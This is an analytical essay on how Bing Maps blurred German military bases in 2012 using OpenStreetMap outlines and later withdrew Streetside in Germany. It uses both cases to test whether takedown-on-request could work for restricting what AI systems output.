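# Hiding sensitive sites on request: Bing Maps in Germany and the restriction of AI outputs

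## Background: how maps and AI systems come to show a place

At the end of January 2012, Microsoft blurred many German military bases in the aerial images on Bing Maps, its online map. *Weekly OSM Summary #36* (Pascal and Dennis, 2012), a mapping newsletter, reported two weeks later that a German agency had requested the blurring. In May 2012, Microsoft took all the German images in Streetside, its street-level service, offline. Computerworld reported that residents had complained about how the company handled requests to blur their houses.

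Both are cases of takedown on request, in which an outside party (the requester, whether a ministry, a military command or a householder) names something and the provider hides or removes it. The procedure has an obvious appeal for AI systems, which can describe a site, interpret a photograph of it and gather what other websites contain about it. A ministry that can give a map company a list of bases could perhaps give an AI developer the same list. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on how each kind of product comes to show a place.

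### How an online map comes together

Much of what an online map displays comes from other organisations. Bing often licenses its data from outside suppliers, according to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Bing Maps*, and Google says its map draws on more than 1,000 third-party sources, from national survey offices to single municipalities.

The overhead pictures in online maps come from aeroplanes and satellites. Survey firms photograph the ground through holes cut in the bottoms of aeroplanes. Satellites cover places that have no such industry, usually in less detail. *Ask a Techspert* (Schottenfels, 2020) describes how Google processes the pictures. Suppliers deliver them as separate red, green and blue images plus a sharper "panchromatic" one, not yet matched to positions on the ground. Google aligns the images and stitches them into one continuous surface, so pictures of neighbouring fields may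 come from different suppliers and different years. Google aims to update big cities every year and smaller ones every three years.

A current example is the base layer of Esri, a maker of mapping software. According to Geoawesome's *Esri Brings Airbus, Vantor and Nearmap Under One Global Imagery Basemap*, it combines satellite pictures of the whole world from Vantor, pictures of about 2,000 cities from Airbus, and aerial photographs of 200 metropolitan areas from Nearmap. One pixel covers 20 centimetres of ground in the version Nearmap gives Esri, compared with about 5.5 centimetres in the version Nearmap's direct subscribers get. The public map can therefore show a coarser copy of a picture that the supplier still sells.

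Street-level pictures come from cars with cameras on the roof. Google had covered more than 10 million miles this way when Escobar described the collection in *Google Maps 101*. Deutsche Welle's *Street View redux* (2011) reported that Microsoft planned its German drives together with the mapping company Navteq. The map company largely takes these pictures itself, and it may hold the unblurred originals.

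However the pictures arrive, the user receives them as tiles. Microsoft's *Bing Maps Tile System* explains that the company draws the entire map in advance at many levels of detail, numbered from 1 to 23, and cuts each version into squares of 256 by 256 pixels. At level *n* the world is 2^*n* tiles wide and 2^*n* tiles high. The ground that one pixel covers is

cos(latitude) × Earth's circumference ÷ (256 × 2^*n*).

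At level 19, each pixel is about 30 centimetres wide on the ground at the equator and 19 centimetres at the latitude of Frankfurt. A single tile there covers roughly 49 metres by 49 metres, so a base one kilometre square fills some 400 tiles, or about a quarter as many one level further out. Every tile has an address made of the digits 0 to 3, with one digit per level. The address starts with that of the larger tile containing it, so tile 213 lies inside tile 21. When someone drags the map, the browser uses these addresses to fetch finished tiles. If the provider replaces the tiles at every level where the base is recognisable, every later visitor gets the replacements.

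### Where in the chain a site can vanish

Masking means blurring, pixelating or replacing part of an image so that a viewer cannot make out a site. The mask is a polygon on the map that outlines the area to hide. Several parties can apply a mask, and they do so at different times.

A government can restrict satellite pictures before they are taken. In the United States, commercial satellite operators need a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which can limit what they collect or sell. *Apple Maps starts blurring US military bases* (Marsden, 2026) gives the example of a 1997 law on pictures of Israel. Under that law, US operators could not sell pictures with a resolution finer than two metres until 2020, when the Commerce Department lowered the limit to 0.4 metres because foreign firms already offered comparable pictures.

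The supplier can also mask the site before delivery. Google sometimes receives pictures with the sensitive parts already blurred, according to Live Science's *15 Secretive Places You Can Now See on Google Earth*. South Korea made such masking a formal condition in February 2026, when it allowed Google to take detailed map data out of the country. According to Yonhap's *Google complies with Korea's security requirements for high-precision map data* (2026), a state institute processes the satellite pictures for security, a local partner passes them on, and Google must immediately replace its existing pictures with them, unaltered.

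The map company can do the masking itself, as Microsoft did in 2012. Apple began masking sites in late October 2026, including Cape Canaveral, several bomber bases and Area 51, and has not said why. Google still showed the same places clearly. Apple's masking was inconsistent even within one site, the Wallops rocket range in Virginia, where Marsden notes that it blurred the airfield but left the launch pads visible.

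Some services let users view old pictures of a place, so these need separate attention. *Now You Don't* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, found that when Google Earth masked a South Korean golf course that hosts an American missile-defence battery, the blur covered every past picture back to 1985. Two satellite companies, Planet Labs and Vantor, still had sharp recent pictures of the course. A mask changes the pictures held by whoever applies it and those they pass on afterwards, but not copies held by others.

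Microsoft promised to blur faces and number plates automatically in its street-level photographs, and blurred houses only when someone objected. Computerworld reported that Google kept its unblurred photographs to improve its blurring software, and later agreed to delete the originals within two months of a request.

Besides imagery, a map can reveal a site through its coordinates and through the names and outlines that people draw on top. Google has removed latitude and longitude for South Korean territory from its maps, according to Reuters' *South Korea says Google has removed Korean coordinates from maps* (2026).

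### OpenStreetMap, the volunteer map

OpenStreetMap consists almost entirely of such names and outlines. Volunteers have built it since 2004, and anyone may edit it. When Microsoft hired OpenStreetMap's founder, Steve Coast, a Microsoft employee called the project "a sort of Wikipedia for maps" on the blog *style is violence*.

The visible map is drawn from a database of points, lines and polygons. Each object has tags that describe it, so a line may be tagged as a road and a closed shape may be tagged as a building and given a name. Security Force Monitor's *OpenStreetMap is (sometimes) a handy database of military and police locations* (2018) counts more than 70,000 ways to describe an object. The group, which researches armies and police forces, searches for one of these tags, "landuse=military", to get a first impression of where a force has its bases, firing ranges and training grounds.

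OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Tag:landuse=military* instructs volunteers to draw the outline of the military area and then add what they know, such as its name, the branch of the armed forces and the type of installation. Bunkers and similar objects often have their own entries. The page welcomes military mapping but warns that local law may forbid it, and that the foundation behind the project generally cannot protect a mapper who gets into trouble.

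Some volunteers know where a site's fence runs because they have walked past it. Many trace it from aerial pictures, and since November 2010 Microsoft has let them use Bing's for this purpose. A person in Stuttgart could open a Bing picture of a barracks, click along its perimeter and save a labelled polygon that anyone in the world could download. The polygon would remain even if Microsoft later masked the barracks.

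### How an AI model produces an answer

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for calculating with them. It has no map tiles or table of places. The weights start out random. The developer assembles training data, such as web pages, books and computer code. A program then has the model predict each next word in the data from the words before it, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word a little more probable. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model predicts well, which requires the weights to capture a good deal of information about the world that the text describes. A model trained on many descriptions of an air base becomes more likely to produce sentences that fit them. It can even repeat some passages word for word, especially ones that occurred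 often, but the developer has not filed those passages under the name of the base.

To answer a question, the model works in the same way, one step at a time. (The steps are "tokens", which are words or pieces of words.) It takes the text so far and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Suppose the answer has reached "The fuel depot lies to the". The model might give "north" a probability of 0.5, "east" 0.2 and thousands of other tokens the rest. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

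P(answer | question) = P(w₁ | question) × P(w₂ | question, w₁) × P(w₃ | question, w₁, w₂) × …

An AI system usually chooses its words partly by chance, so the same question can get differently worded answers. A wrong guess about the depot will read as smoothly as a right one.

Many models also take images. The system cuts the image into small patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and feeds these lists into the model alongside the words. A user can then upload a photograph and ask what the building is or where the photographer stood. The developer may never have had a copy of that photograph.

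An AI system can also get information through retrieval. While answering, the system can query a search engine or a map database and add the results to the model's input as text. The model then uses this text to write its answer, which may contain facts that were not in its training data, including facts published that morning.

Developers can train a model further so that it refuses some requests it would otherwise answer. They can add filters, which are separate programs, often smaller models, that check the user's request or the draft answer and block it if it falls into a forbidden category. Refusals and filters are both output restrictions, which stop certain answers but may leave the underlying knowledge in the model's weights. Developers can also intervene earlier, when they choose the training data. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*, a series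 chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, developers tend to combine such safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage.

### What kind of information is at stake

The comparison concerns capability-relevant information, meaning information that makes a harmful act noticeably easier for someone who has it. Whether information qualifies depends on the act. For example, the height of a fence helps an intruder on foot but is useless to a missile crew. It also depends on how much the information helps, and people can disagree about what counts as noticeable.

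Information that could help an attacker is different from secret information, though people often treat them as the same. Secrecy concerns who has permission to see something. A state can classify a document that would help no attacker, and many useful facts were never secret. *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (Vandermeersch, 2026), an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, found detailed and potentially sensitive information about bases in the Middle East on map services open to anyone, including dozens of labels for headquarters, sleeping quarters, gyms and fuel points. Nobody classifies the location of a gym, but an attacker choosing a target could use it. *Online Maps Reveal Sensitive Information on U.S. Military Bases* (Crowe, 2026) concludes from the investigation that whether a map labels a site matters, as well as whether it blurs the image.

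Private information is about an identifiable person, who may want it hidden even if they do not fear an attack. This was presumably true of most householders who objected to Streetside, although a picture of a back gate could also interest a burglar.

Information that is merely embarrassing harms only a reputation, but the person it embarrasses has an incentive to call it dangerous. The hard cases involve information that is both embarrassing and dangerous. In March 2026, the press reported that parts of the missile-defence battery on the Korean golf course were moving to the Middle East. In April, the American commander in Korea told the Senate that no such system had moved. Clear pictures of the site would help an enemy track the battery. As the Federation of American Scientists points out, they would also help journalists and the public find out which account was true.

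### The argument from maps to AI

Someone who takes the German cases as a precedent reasons roughly that map companies hid things when outsiders asked, and AI developers are also companies whose products show things, so they can do the same. This reasoning depends on five premises.

1. **A requester can list the sensitive sites and match each one exactly to what the provider must hide.** For a map, the match is a polygon around the base.
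2. **A provider can handle requests accurately in large numbers.** It has to find the right house or base each time, and leave the neighbours alone.
3. **Hiding a site reduces harm by more than it costs.** The costs include the loss to everyone who had a good reason to look.
4. **Someone can check whether a request is justified.** Otherwise the procedure serves the embarrassed as readily as the endangered.
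5. **There is a stored item whose alteration ends the disclosure.** On Bing Maps, the candidate is the set of tiles that show the site.

The conclusion is that takedown on request would work for AI. A ministry would name a site, the developer would make the change, and the system would stop giving out information that would help someone attack the site. The argument holds only if all five premises are true of AI systems as well as of maps. Microsoft's masking of the bases doesn't show that all five were true even of Bing. The next sections test the premises, beginning with what happened in Germany.

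## The blurring of German military bases in Bing Maps

At the end of January 2012, many German military bases were blurred beyond recognition in both of Bing's aerial views. The ordinary view looks straight down. The other, Bird's Eye, came from low-flying aircraft that photographed the ground at 45 degrees, so it showed the walls of buildings as well as their roofs. OpenStreetMap's volunteers noticed the blurring because they traced their own map from Bing's pictures.

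A mask drawn for the aerial view may not cover the same site in Bird's Eye. From straight above, a polygon along the perimeter fence covers everything inside it. At Bird's Eye's 45-degree angle, the top of a 15-metre building appears about 15 metres further from the camera than its base, so a building close to the far fence would stick out of the mask. Microsoft must have either enlarged the masks for Bird's Eye or left some roofs showing, but the volunteers' posts do not record which.

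By the evening of 30 January the volunteers already suspected that the masks had come from OpenStreetMap's own outlines of military land. ThomasB (2012), in *Abuse of OSM data / censorship in Germany*, a post to the project's mailing list, linked to two web pages of evidence that the blurred areas followed those outlines. He asked whether the foundation behind the project would investigate, and whether it would delete what volunteers had drawn inside the outlines if the German government demanded it, or take legal advice first. He worried that an agency that had persuaded Microsoft to hide imagery might next try to have the map itself removed.

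The claim that an agency was involved comes from Steve Coast, who had founded OpenStreetMap and by then worked for Microsoft. Pascal and Dennis cited him when they reported the request in their newsletter, but they did not name the agency. The OpenStreetMap Wiki attributes the request to "the German government", which may be a looser version of Coast's account. The same newsletter issue mentions that Bing had updated or added aerial pictures, so the masks may have arrived with a routine update.

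### Why matching outlines are evidence of copying

A polygon in OpenStreetMap is a list of coordinates, one pair for each corner. A volunteer who traces a barracks has to decide, for example, whether the car park outside the gate belongs to the site, whether a curved stretch of fence needs five corners or twelve, and where the fence runs when trees cover it. Two people who trace the same barracks from the same picture will therefore produce similar shapes with different coordinates.

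A rough calculation shows how much an exact match is worth. Suppose that an outline has 20 corners, and that a second person happens to choose the same 20. Suppose also that this person has a one-in-four chance of placing each corner within half a metre of where the first person put it. If the corners are independent, the chance of agreement at all of them is

(1/4)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000,000,000,000.

The corners are not independent, because someone who draws a little outside the fence on one side will probably do so on the others. The true chance is therefore higher, though still very small, and it shrinks with each additional base that matches. A volunteer could easily make the comparison by laying an OpenStreetMap outline over Bing's picture and seeing whether the blur stopped at the line.

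Matching outlines can have innocent explanations, such as both parties using the same official survey. Frederik Ramm, an OpenStreetMap contributor, at first thought the evidence too thin, but by the end of March he considered the copying proven beyond reasonable doubt. Ramm (2012), in *Applications systematically consuming Bing Aerial tiles*, explained that volunteers had found an overwhelming number of exact matches, and that many different people had traced these areas by hand rather than importing them from another dataset. Any other source would have had to contain the personal habits and mistakes of all those people. OpenStreetMap also keeps the earlier versions of each object, so anyone could check that an outline was older than the blur and therefore had not been traced from it.

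It is less clear how many masks matched. The OpenStreetMap Wiki mentions "several" perfect matches, a much weaker claim than Ramm's, and neither gives a count. Some masks certainly differed, because another contributor, Jochen Topf, observed that Bing's outlines were better than OpenStreetMap's in places. Somebody had apparently corrected some of the masks or added others from another source. This doesn't weaken the evidence from the exact matches, which still need an explanation.

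### From denial to a slow correction

Microsoft first denied using OpenStreetMap's data. According to Ramm, the company took ten days to admit it. A senior member of the Bing team made the admission on IRC, a text chat system, and Peteris Krisjanis, a participant in the March discussion, dismissed it as unofficial. In about mid-February, Bing promised to redo the masks without the volunteers' data, but six weeks later it had not done so.

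Microsoft's handling of the copying annoyed Ramm more than the copying itself. He thought Microsoft could at least have credited OpenStreetMap while the old masks stayed up. He also wanted an apology. He quoted the response the volunteers got instead, "We understand this is objectionable to some members of the OSM community", which sounded to him as if only a few pedants had complained.

Microsoft had announced that it would finish removing OpenStreetMap's outlines by the middle of the year, but it was still removing them in October. In *What is the point of having a restrictive license* (Koppenhoefer, 2012), the contributor Martin Koppenhoefer withdrew a complaint he had made earlier that day that nothing had happened. He had followed some links and still found masks with OpenStreetMap's outlines, but then learned that Bing was reportedly using other sources to blur its newest pictures.

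The delay was probably due to Bing's use of tiles. To change a mask, Microsoft had to go back to the unblurred picture, apply the new mask and cut the tiles again. Waiting to do this until new pictures came in would have saved work, and would explain why the newest imagery had different masks while older imagery kept the old ones.

### The argument about the licence

OpenStreetMap's data was then licensed under CC-BY-SA, which let anyone use it if they credited the project and released their adaptations under the same terms. Ramm complained about the missing credit. Topf went much further in the same discussion (2012). He argued that because Microsoft had worked the outlines into Bing's images, the images had themselves become CC-BY-SA, and anyone who had downloaded them could do as they liked with them. He added that Coast was surely already updating the terms and conditions, which suggests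 that he was not entirely serious.

The discussion had begun when Martijn van Exel asked whether applications built around OpenStreetMap were downloading Bing's tiles in bulk, which he understood Microsoft's terms to forbid. If Topf was right, part of that prohibition had lapsed.

Simon Poole (2012) called the idea "very silly" and replied that a minor breach of the licence does not change Microsoft's rights in its own product. OpenStreetMap could ask the company to stop distributing the material and perhaps claim damages. Krisjanis compared the case with a commercial program that contains code under the GPL, a licence with a similar share-alike condition. Such a program does not become free software, and its maker gets the chance to remove the code or change the licence. He added that the breach affected only the pictures with blurred patches. Topf answered that Bing's imagery was one big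 work, which Microsoft cut into tiles only to make downloading quicker.

Poole had the stronger argument. Copying someone's work gives the owner a claim against the copier, but it doesn't normally make the copier's own work free for anyone to use. Even Ramm agreed that Microsoft's photographs had probably not become free. None of these contributors proposed going to court, and Topf ended by calling the Bing team "our friends". OpenStreetMap could also have lost Microsoft's permission to trace from Bing's pictures, which it had received little more than a year earlier.

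The dispute matters here because complying with OpenStreetMap's licence would have undermined the blurring. A credit to OpenStreetMap on the blurred pictures would have pointed every viewer to a labelled outline of the hidden base. OpenStreetMap was also about to adopt a new licence that, as Topf understood it, would not have affected Microsoft's pictures but would have required the company to hand over its improved outlines. The volunteers would then have received a corrected list of places that a German agency wanted to hide, and could have published it.

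### Who drew up the list

The exact matches show that outlines from OpenStreetMap ended up in Microsoft's masks, but not who put them there. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki, the German government gave the polygons to Microsoft and may have exported them from OpenStreetMap. An employee of the agency could have done this in an afternoon by searching Germany for everything tagged "landuse=military" and saving the result. In that case Microsoft's denial may have been honest, since its staff would have believed they were working with official data.

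Alternatively, the agency may have sent a list of names, or only a general request, and left Microsoft to find the boundaries. Someone at Microsoft or a contractor would then have taken the outlines from the most convenient source. Ramm wrote that Bing "used" the data, which is consistent with both possibilities. The admission on IRC may have settled the question, but neither his post nor the wiki's summary includes that detail.

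The blurring of former bases may be evidence that the choice of sites, as well as their boundaries, came from OpenStreetMap. ThomasB noted that the blurring also covered land that the military had used only in past years, and a user of OpenStreetMap's help site later asked whom to contact to have a former military area unblurred in Bing's pictures. A defence ministry ought to know which bases it has given up, but an outline in OpenStreetMap keeps its military tag until a volunteer changes it. The blurring of former bases would also make sense if the agency's own records were out of date, or if it still had reasons to protect the land, such as buried munitions or a plan to return.

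An agency might even have preferred to send public outlines rather than its own. An official list of sensitive sites is itself sensitive because it gathers information that an outsider would otherwise have to assemble, and sending it to a foreign company creates a copy outside the agency's control. A list that anyone can download reveals nothing new, but it contains only what the volunteers already knew.

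### What German law says about showing a base

The newsletter's account of Coast's statement includes no legal basis for the request. Several German rules restrict pictures of military sites, but none fits the case well.

The source closest to the subject is a set of Bavarian rules on civilian maps, Gesetze Bayern's *Kartographische Darstellung schutzwürdiger militärischer Anlagen und Schutzbereiche in zivilen Karten und Plänen*. A map-maker may show a military installation if people beyond the immediate area plainly know that it exists, or if the map needs it to serve its purpose or to make sense. The same test applies to any label or symbol describing the installation's purpose. Once a map passes the test, the rules do not restrict ordinary installations, which include barracks, training and testing grounds, staff buildings, military schools and hospitals. However, the map should show only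 the extent of the site, and anyone who wants to show more should obtain consent from the regional administration of the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces.

Sites that the state has declared secret need that consent before they appear on a map at all. They usually have signs marking a "military security area" or a "restricted zone".

An OpenStreetMap polygon around a barracks shows roughly what the Bavarian rules allow without prior approval. A sharp aerial photograph shows much more, including the number of vehicles in the yard and the paths between the buildings. Blurring the inside of the polygon reduces the photograph to about the level of detail the rules permit on a map. The agency may have had something similar in mind, but the rules cover only maps and plans in one of sixteen federal states, so they can hardly have been the basis for a request about bases across Germany.

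Federal law is stricter about "protective areas", where, for military defence, an act of 1956 limits what owners may do with their land. The act allows such areas to appear only in official plans, such as land-use plans, and only with permission, and the Bavarian rules repeat this requirement. In *Spotten erlaubt*, a talk on what plane-spotters may photograph, Chocholaty (2014) cites fines of up to 5,000 euros for violations. The authorities can also confiscate the camera, the photographs and any sketches. The act could have supported a request to blur particular sites, but an ordinary base is not a protective area just because soldiers live there.

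Section 109g of the Criminal Code makes it an offence to depict military sites in a way that endangers security. It dates from the years when West Germany was building its new army. The draft before the Bundestag at the time covered making a picture or description of a military installation and passing one on, with a separate paragraph for photographs from aircraft. In *Tatort Lufthoheit*, Bock and Mikolajewski (2025) use the example of drones to explain how the offence works today. It covers photographs of barracks, airfields, munitions depots and naval bases. The paragraph on aerial photographs also covers land with no military use.

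For a conviction, the picture must also cause a concrete danger to the security of the country or the fighting power of its troops. This is a fairly high threshold, and the courts judge the danger mainly by how sensitive the photographed objects are. The photographer must also know of the danger. On this reading, a company that publishes pictures of the whole country without studying any particular base would seldom commit the offence. After a letter from a defence agency, however, the company could less easily say that it had been unaware of the danger. An agency could therefore use section 109g to pressure a map company even where a conviction was unlikely. Whether this happened in 2012 is unknown.

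The Satellite Data Security Act seems from its name to be the most relevant law. It came into force on 1 December 2007, according to *Nationale Datensicherheitspolitik für raumgestützte Erdfernerkundungssysteme* (2008), a background paper from the economics ministry (BMWi). BSI, the federal office for IT security, says the reason for the act was that companies in Germany were building satellites whose pictures were as good as those of military satellites, and meant to sell the pictures around the world.

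Under the act, a company that sells data from a high-grade satellite must check each order for sensitivity. Schmidt-Tedd and Papperitz, of the German Aerospace Center, described this check to the Bundestag as the first of two stages of control while the act was still a bill. The finished act puts the check in section 17 and adds a duty to keep records and a system of permits, which gives the state a role (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2007). An order can therefore be refused because of what it shows and who wants it, and the company does not have to alter the picture for everybody.

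The act has two gaps that affect Bing's pictures of Germany. It covers satellite data, but the Bird's Eye images were taken from aircraft. Much of the straight-down imagery probably was too, since Microsoft had arranged for aerial coverage of all of Western Europe at 30 centimetres per pixel. The act also controls only the first release of data by the original seller, so it does not cover a map company that buys pictures already on the market.

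The act is still in force. The German government last amended the ordinance that sets its technical limits, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zum Satellitendatensicherheitsgesetz* (2008), in October 2023. Satellite companies want to loosen the act. Planet Labs' *Satellitendatensicherheitsgesetz* (2026), an entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, calls for an update alongside a national space act that the ministries are still negotiating. Another submission from July 2026, *Vorschlag für eine zielgerichtete Reform des SatDSiG und der SatDSiV*, proposes new resolution thresholds and a complete overhaul of the sensitivity check.

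These rules gave a German agency plausible reasons to ask Microsoft to blur bases. They did not plainly oblige the company to blur ordinary ones, and it may simply have agreed to do so.

### What Microsoft would say about it

About a year after the blurring, the BuzzFeed journalist John Herrman asked Microsoft whether it censored satellite images. *How Google And Bing Maps Control What You Can See* quotes a spokesperson's reply that the company had a "complex process for blurring" in line with the legal requirements of various countries. Microsoft blurred pictures at different points in production, depending on where, when and how it had acquired them. The spokesperson would not give details, citing "various agreements with governments". Herrman suspected that the reply referred to faces and number plates in street-level photographs, but the spokesperson confirmed that the policy also applied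 to satellite imagery.

The reply shows that Microsoft blurred overhead pictures as a matter of policy and had promised some governments not to discuss how. It does not mention Germany, so it cannot prove that an agreement lay behind the masks of 2012. Such agreements differ from legal requirements because anyone can look up a law and argue about what it demands, while only the parties know the terms of a confidential agreement. If Germany had one, this would explain why Coast, who otherwise spoke freely with the volunteers, seems to have told them so little.

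Google, by contrast, told Herrman that it discussed governments' requests but had never blurred an image as a result, although some of its suppliers might have. Complex's *Google Maps offers a subjective view of the world* (2013) concluded from Herrman's investigation that plausible deniability is built into the way online maps are made. In the German case, Microsoft could point to an agency, the agency remained anonymous, and the outlines belonged to volunteers who had not wanted to be involved.

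### How good the list was

The German case partly supports the first premise of the argument from maps to AI, that a requester can supply an exact list. A base's fence can be drawn as a polygon, and software can blur everything inside it. Microsoft masked many bases this way. The volunteers complained about where the outlines came from and about land that no longer belonged on the list, but they did not report that the blurring had failed to hide what was inside.

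The list was much less exact than the premise requires. It included land that the military had left, and some of its outlines were presumably rough, since Topf found better ones elsewhere in the same set. It may also have omitted sites. Insofar as the sites were chosen from OpenStreetMap, the masks missed every installation that no volunteer had yet drawn, and those would tend to be the least conspicuous. Nobody outside the agency could check for missing sites without a better list.

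Herrman's article describes a site that would have been hard to put on a list. In February 2013 *Wired* published a Bing Maps picture of what was reportedly a secret CIA drone base in the Saudi desert, at a spot where Google showed only sand. The satellite-imagery expert Stefan Geens thought the most likely reason for the difference was that Microsoft had received newer pictures a little earlier. To get the base masked in advance, the CIA would have had to tell Microsoft where it was. An agency can safely name a barracks that everyone in town knows about, but a request to mask a secret site reveals it to at least one more organisation. A visible blur may reveal it to many more, as FAS's *Widespread Blurring of Satellite Images Reveals Secret Facilities* reports from other countries.

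The German outlines, by contrast, were public before the request and stayed public afterwards. Anyone could run the same search for "landuse=military" to find the places Microsoft had probably blurred. Blurring could therefore hide details inside a base, such as vehicles or the layout of buildings, but not its location.

A list of bases also needs upkeep, because armies close sites and open new ones. The agency had a reason to report a new base but little reason to report one it had given up. Without a public list, a former base's neighbours and new owners could not check whether it was still meant to be blurred. Householders who objected to Streetside had a procedure for requests, but the person who wanted the former military area unblurred had to ask strangers on a help site whom to write to.

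## The withdrawal of Bing Streetside in Germany

Householders had a procedure for objecting to Streetside because a regulator had insisted on one. In April 2011, Microsoft announced that camera cars would photograph about 50 German cities over the next 18 months. It planned to handle objections only once the pictures were online. Residents would find their house in Streetside, mark it and leave an email address. Microsoft spokesman Thomas Baumgärtner told Deutsche Welle that staff in the United States could carry out a request within 48 hours.

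Thomas Kranig, who headed the Bavarian data protection authority for private companies, objected within days. He wanted residents to be able to have their houses excluded before any pictures appeared. McGee, in *Bing's Streetside Already Facing Objections In Germany*, noted that some German articles reported that he had promised further talks, while another seemed to report that he had threatened a ban.

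Kranig's office dealt with Microsoft on behalf of all the German authorities because the company's German subsidiary was in Munich. BayLDA's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2011/2012*, the Bavarian authority's report on those two years, quotes the 2008 resolution on which the authorities based their legal position. On this view, a photograph of a house is normally personal data, because its coordinates tie it to an address, and the address leads to the owner and the residents. Owners and residents must therefore be able to stop its publication. Google had agreed to a list of 13 conditions in June 2009, and the Bavarian authority used the same list in its talks with Microsoft.

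Computerworld (2012) reported that Microsoft did not consider a picture of a house to be personal data. On 23 May 2011, the day the cars set out, Olivier Blanchard, who ran Microsoft's online business in Germany, defended the original plan in an interview (The Local, *Microsoft starts filming for 'Streetside' online map service*, 2011). He pointed to a code of conduct from the trade association Bitkom, which did not require companies to take objections in advance. Microsoft changed its plan less than three weeks later, when Ralph Haupter, the head of Microsoft in Germany, said that residents could object both before and after the launch (The Local, *Microsoft offers opt-out for 'Streetside' online map service*).

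### From an objection to a blurred façade

Microsoft accepted advance objections from 1 August to 30 September 2011. Landesverwaltungsamt Sachsen-Anhalt's *Widerspruch gegen Hausveröffentlichungen im Internetdienst Bing Maps Streetside von Microsoft* (2011), a press notice from an eastern state, describes the procedure. Residents could submit Microsoft's form online or post it to Munich. The form asked for the address and details such as the number of storeys and the colour of the house. Microsoft promised to confirm receipt of the objection, make the building unrecognisable, and then delete the data submitted on the form.

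Many of these forms described houses that no camera car had yet passed, because the deadline was the same for the whole country and residents could not know which areas Microsoft would photograph or publish. Microsoft could not match such a form to a picture until it had photographed the house, and by then the description might be out of date, for example if the owner had repainted.

Once a house had been photographed, a person or a program had to find its façade in the picture to blur it. A camera car records its own position, but not which front door belongs to which address. This hardly matters for a detached house with a garden on each side. In a terrace of identical houses, however, the number of storeys and the colour don't identify the right one, and an error of a few metres blurs the neighbour's house instead. A corner house also has a second façade on a different street from the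 one in its address.

The blur then had to appear in every picture that showed the house, because a single missed picture would have exposed it. Streetside let users move along a road step by step, so the same façade appeared from several positions and angles. Microsoft also planned a "Block View", in which users could move a whole block at a time, and the façade would have had to be blurred there too.

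The shape of the blur was also a difficulty. Google's earlier manual method also removed the scenery around a house, such as trees and street signs. In *Street View comes to 20 German cities*, Tuerk (2010) announced a new method, first used in Germany, that covered only the house. This tighter blur leaves less room for error about where the house ends.

After the launch, residents could click a button in any panorama, or send a form or a letter. The button made matching requests to houses much easier, because the person who knew the house best pointed to it. However, the house was already online by then, which Kranig had wanted to prevent.

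Residents did not have to give reasons, whichever route they took. Microsoft's staff had to find and blur every house that someone flagged, but they did not have to decide whether, for example, a fear of burglars was reasonable.

The Bavarian authority checked some of the results. Shortly before the launch, its officials met Microsoft's representatives, looked at samples in a preview and concluded that the company had carried out the objections properly. BayLDA does not give the number of samples, which matters a good deal. Suppose that 40,000 of the requests concerned houses in the published pictures, and that Microsoft got one in a hundred wrong. That would leave 400 households with a reason to complain. An inspector who picked 50 requests at random would find no mistake at all with a probability of

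0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

Reducing this probability to 5 per cent would take about 300 samples. The inspection could therefore have been honest and still missed hundreds of errors.

Deleting the forms protected residents from having Microsoft keep a list of people who valued their privacy, but it may have made later corrections harder. If a blur disappeared when Microsoft reprocessed a picture, the company would have needed some other record to notice.

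### How many people objected

Published totals of objections to Streetside range from 40,000 to 90,000, mostly because they come from different dates. The German press reported 40,000 at the end of August 2011, about halfway through the objection period. In October, The Local's *Microsoft's Streetside better accepted than Google's Street View* reported fewer than 90,000. McGee's *After Little Resistance in Germany, Bing Expands Streetside Photos Across Europe* gave "about 90,000", based on German news reports from the same time.

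The best figure for objections is 80,818, which Microsoft gave the Bavarian authority as the total for the two months. "Fewer than 90,000" is consistent with it, and "about 90,000" was probably a looser version of the same statement. In May 2012, *Der Spiegel* reported that 80,000 people had objected so far. Either very few people had objected since the launch, or the magazine was repeating the old total.

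Google received far more objections. According to *Street View in Germany* (Breitenbach 2010), its Street View went online in Germany's 20 largest cities in November 2010 with blurring for 244,000 objections, about 3 per cent of the households affected. Google took on 200 extra people to process them.

None of these totals is an exact count of houses. Google's spokeswoman said in Deutsche Welle's *Google responds* that the letters Google had received included duplicates, spam and complaints about other products. Several tenants could also object to the same apartment building.

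Microsoft attributed the lower number to a "growing appreciation for geo-data services". Both companies gave people about the same amount of time to submit requests. Microsoft's advance period lasted two months, and Google had doubled its online period from four weeks to eight, as it announced in *Street View*. McGee mistakenly thought Microsoft had accepted requests for six months and Google for only one, and so found the gap more striking.

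McGee's other explanation, that Google dominated the German search market, is more convincing. Google had also gone first, and the consumer protection minister, Ilse Aigner, had campaigned against it. The difference in objections was larger than the totals suggest, since Google's came from 20 cities and Microsoft's from the whole country. Microsoft's 80,818 objections equal about 0.2 per cent of Germany's roughly 40 million households. But people in villages that no camera car was due to visit had little reason to object, so this percentage somewhat understates opposition to Streetside.

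### Why Microsoft switched Streetside off

The first German pictures went online at the end of December 2011, and by March 2012 Streetside covered 31 cities and areas, including Berlin and Munich. From Sunday, 20 May, visitors saw only a message that Streetside was not available there. Two days later, Microsoft explained that a "limited number of customers" had raised concerns about how it was handling their blurring requests (McGee, 2012, *Microsoft Turns Off Streetside Imagery In Germany Over Photo Blurring Concerns*). Baumgärtner told Computerworld that these were "single incidents" and that no data protection agency had initiated the complaints. He would not say how many complaints there were.

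Accounts commonly say that Microsoft gave in to a large number of objections. Softpedia (2012) wrote that same week of "numerous complaints" from the local population, and later accounts also attribute the removal to numerous requests.

The timing is evidence against the claim that Microsoft withdrew Streetside because of the number of blurring requests. Most of the objections arrived in August and September 2011, and Microsoft still launched the service three months later. If the number of requests had been the problem, Microsoft would have had reason to give up before the launch. Later accounts have probably confused the roughly 80,000 people who asked for a blur with the unknown number who complained about what happened to their requests.

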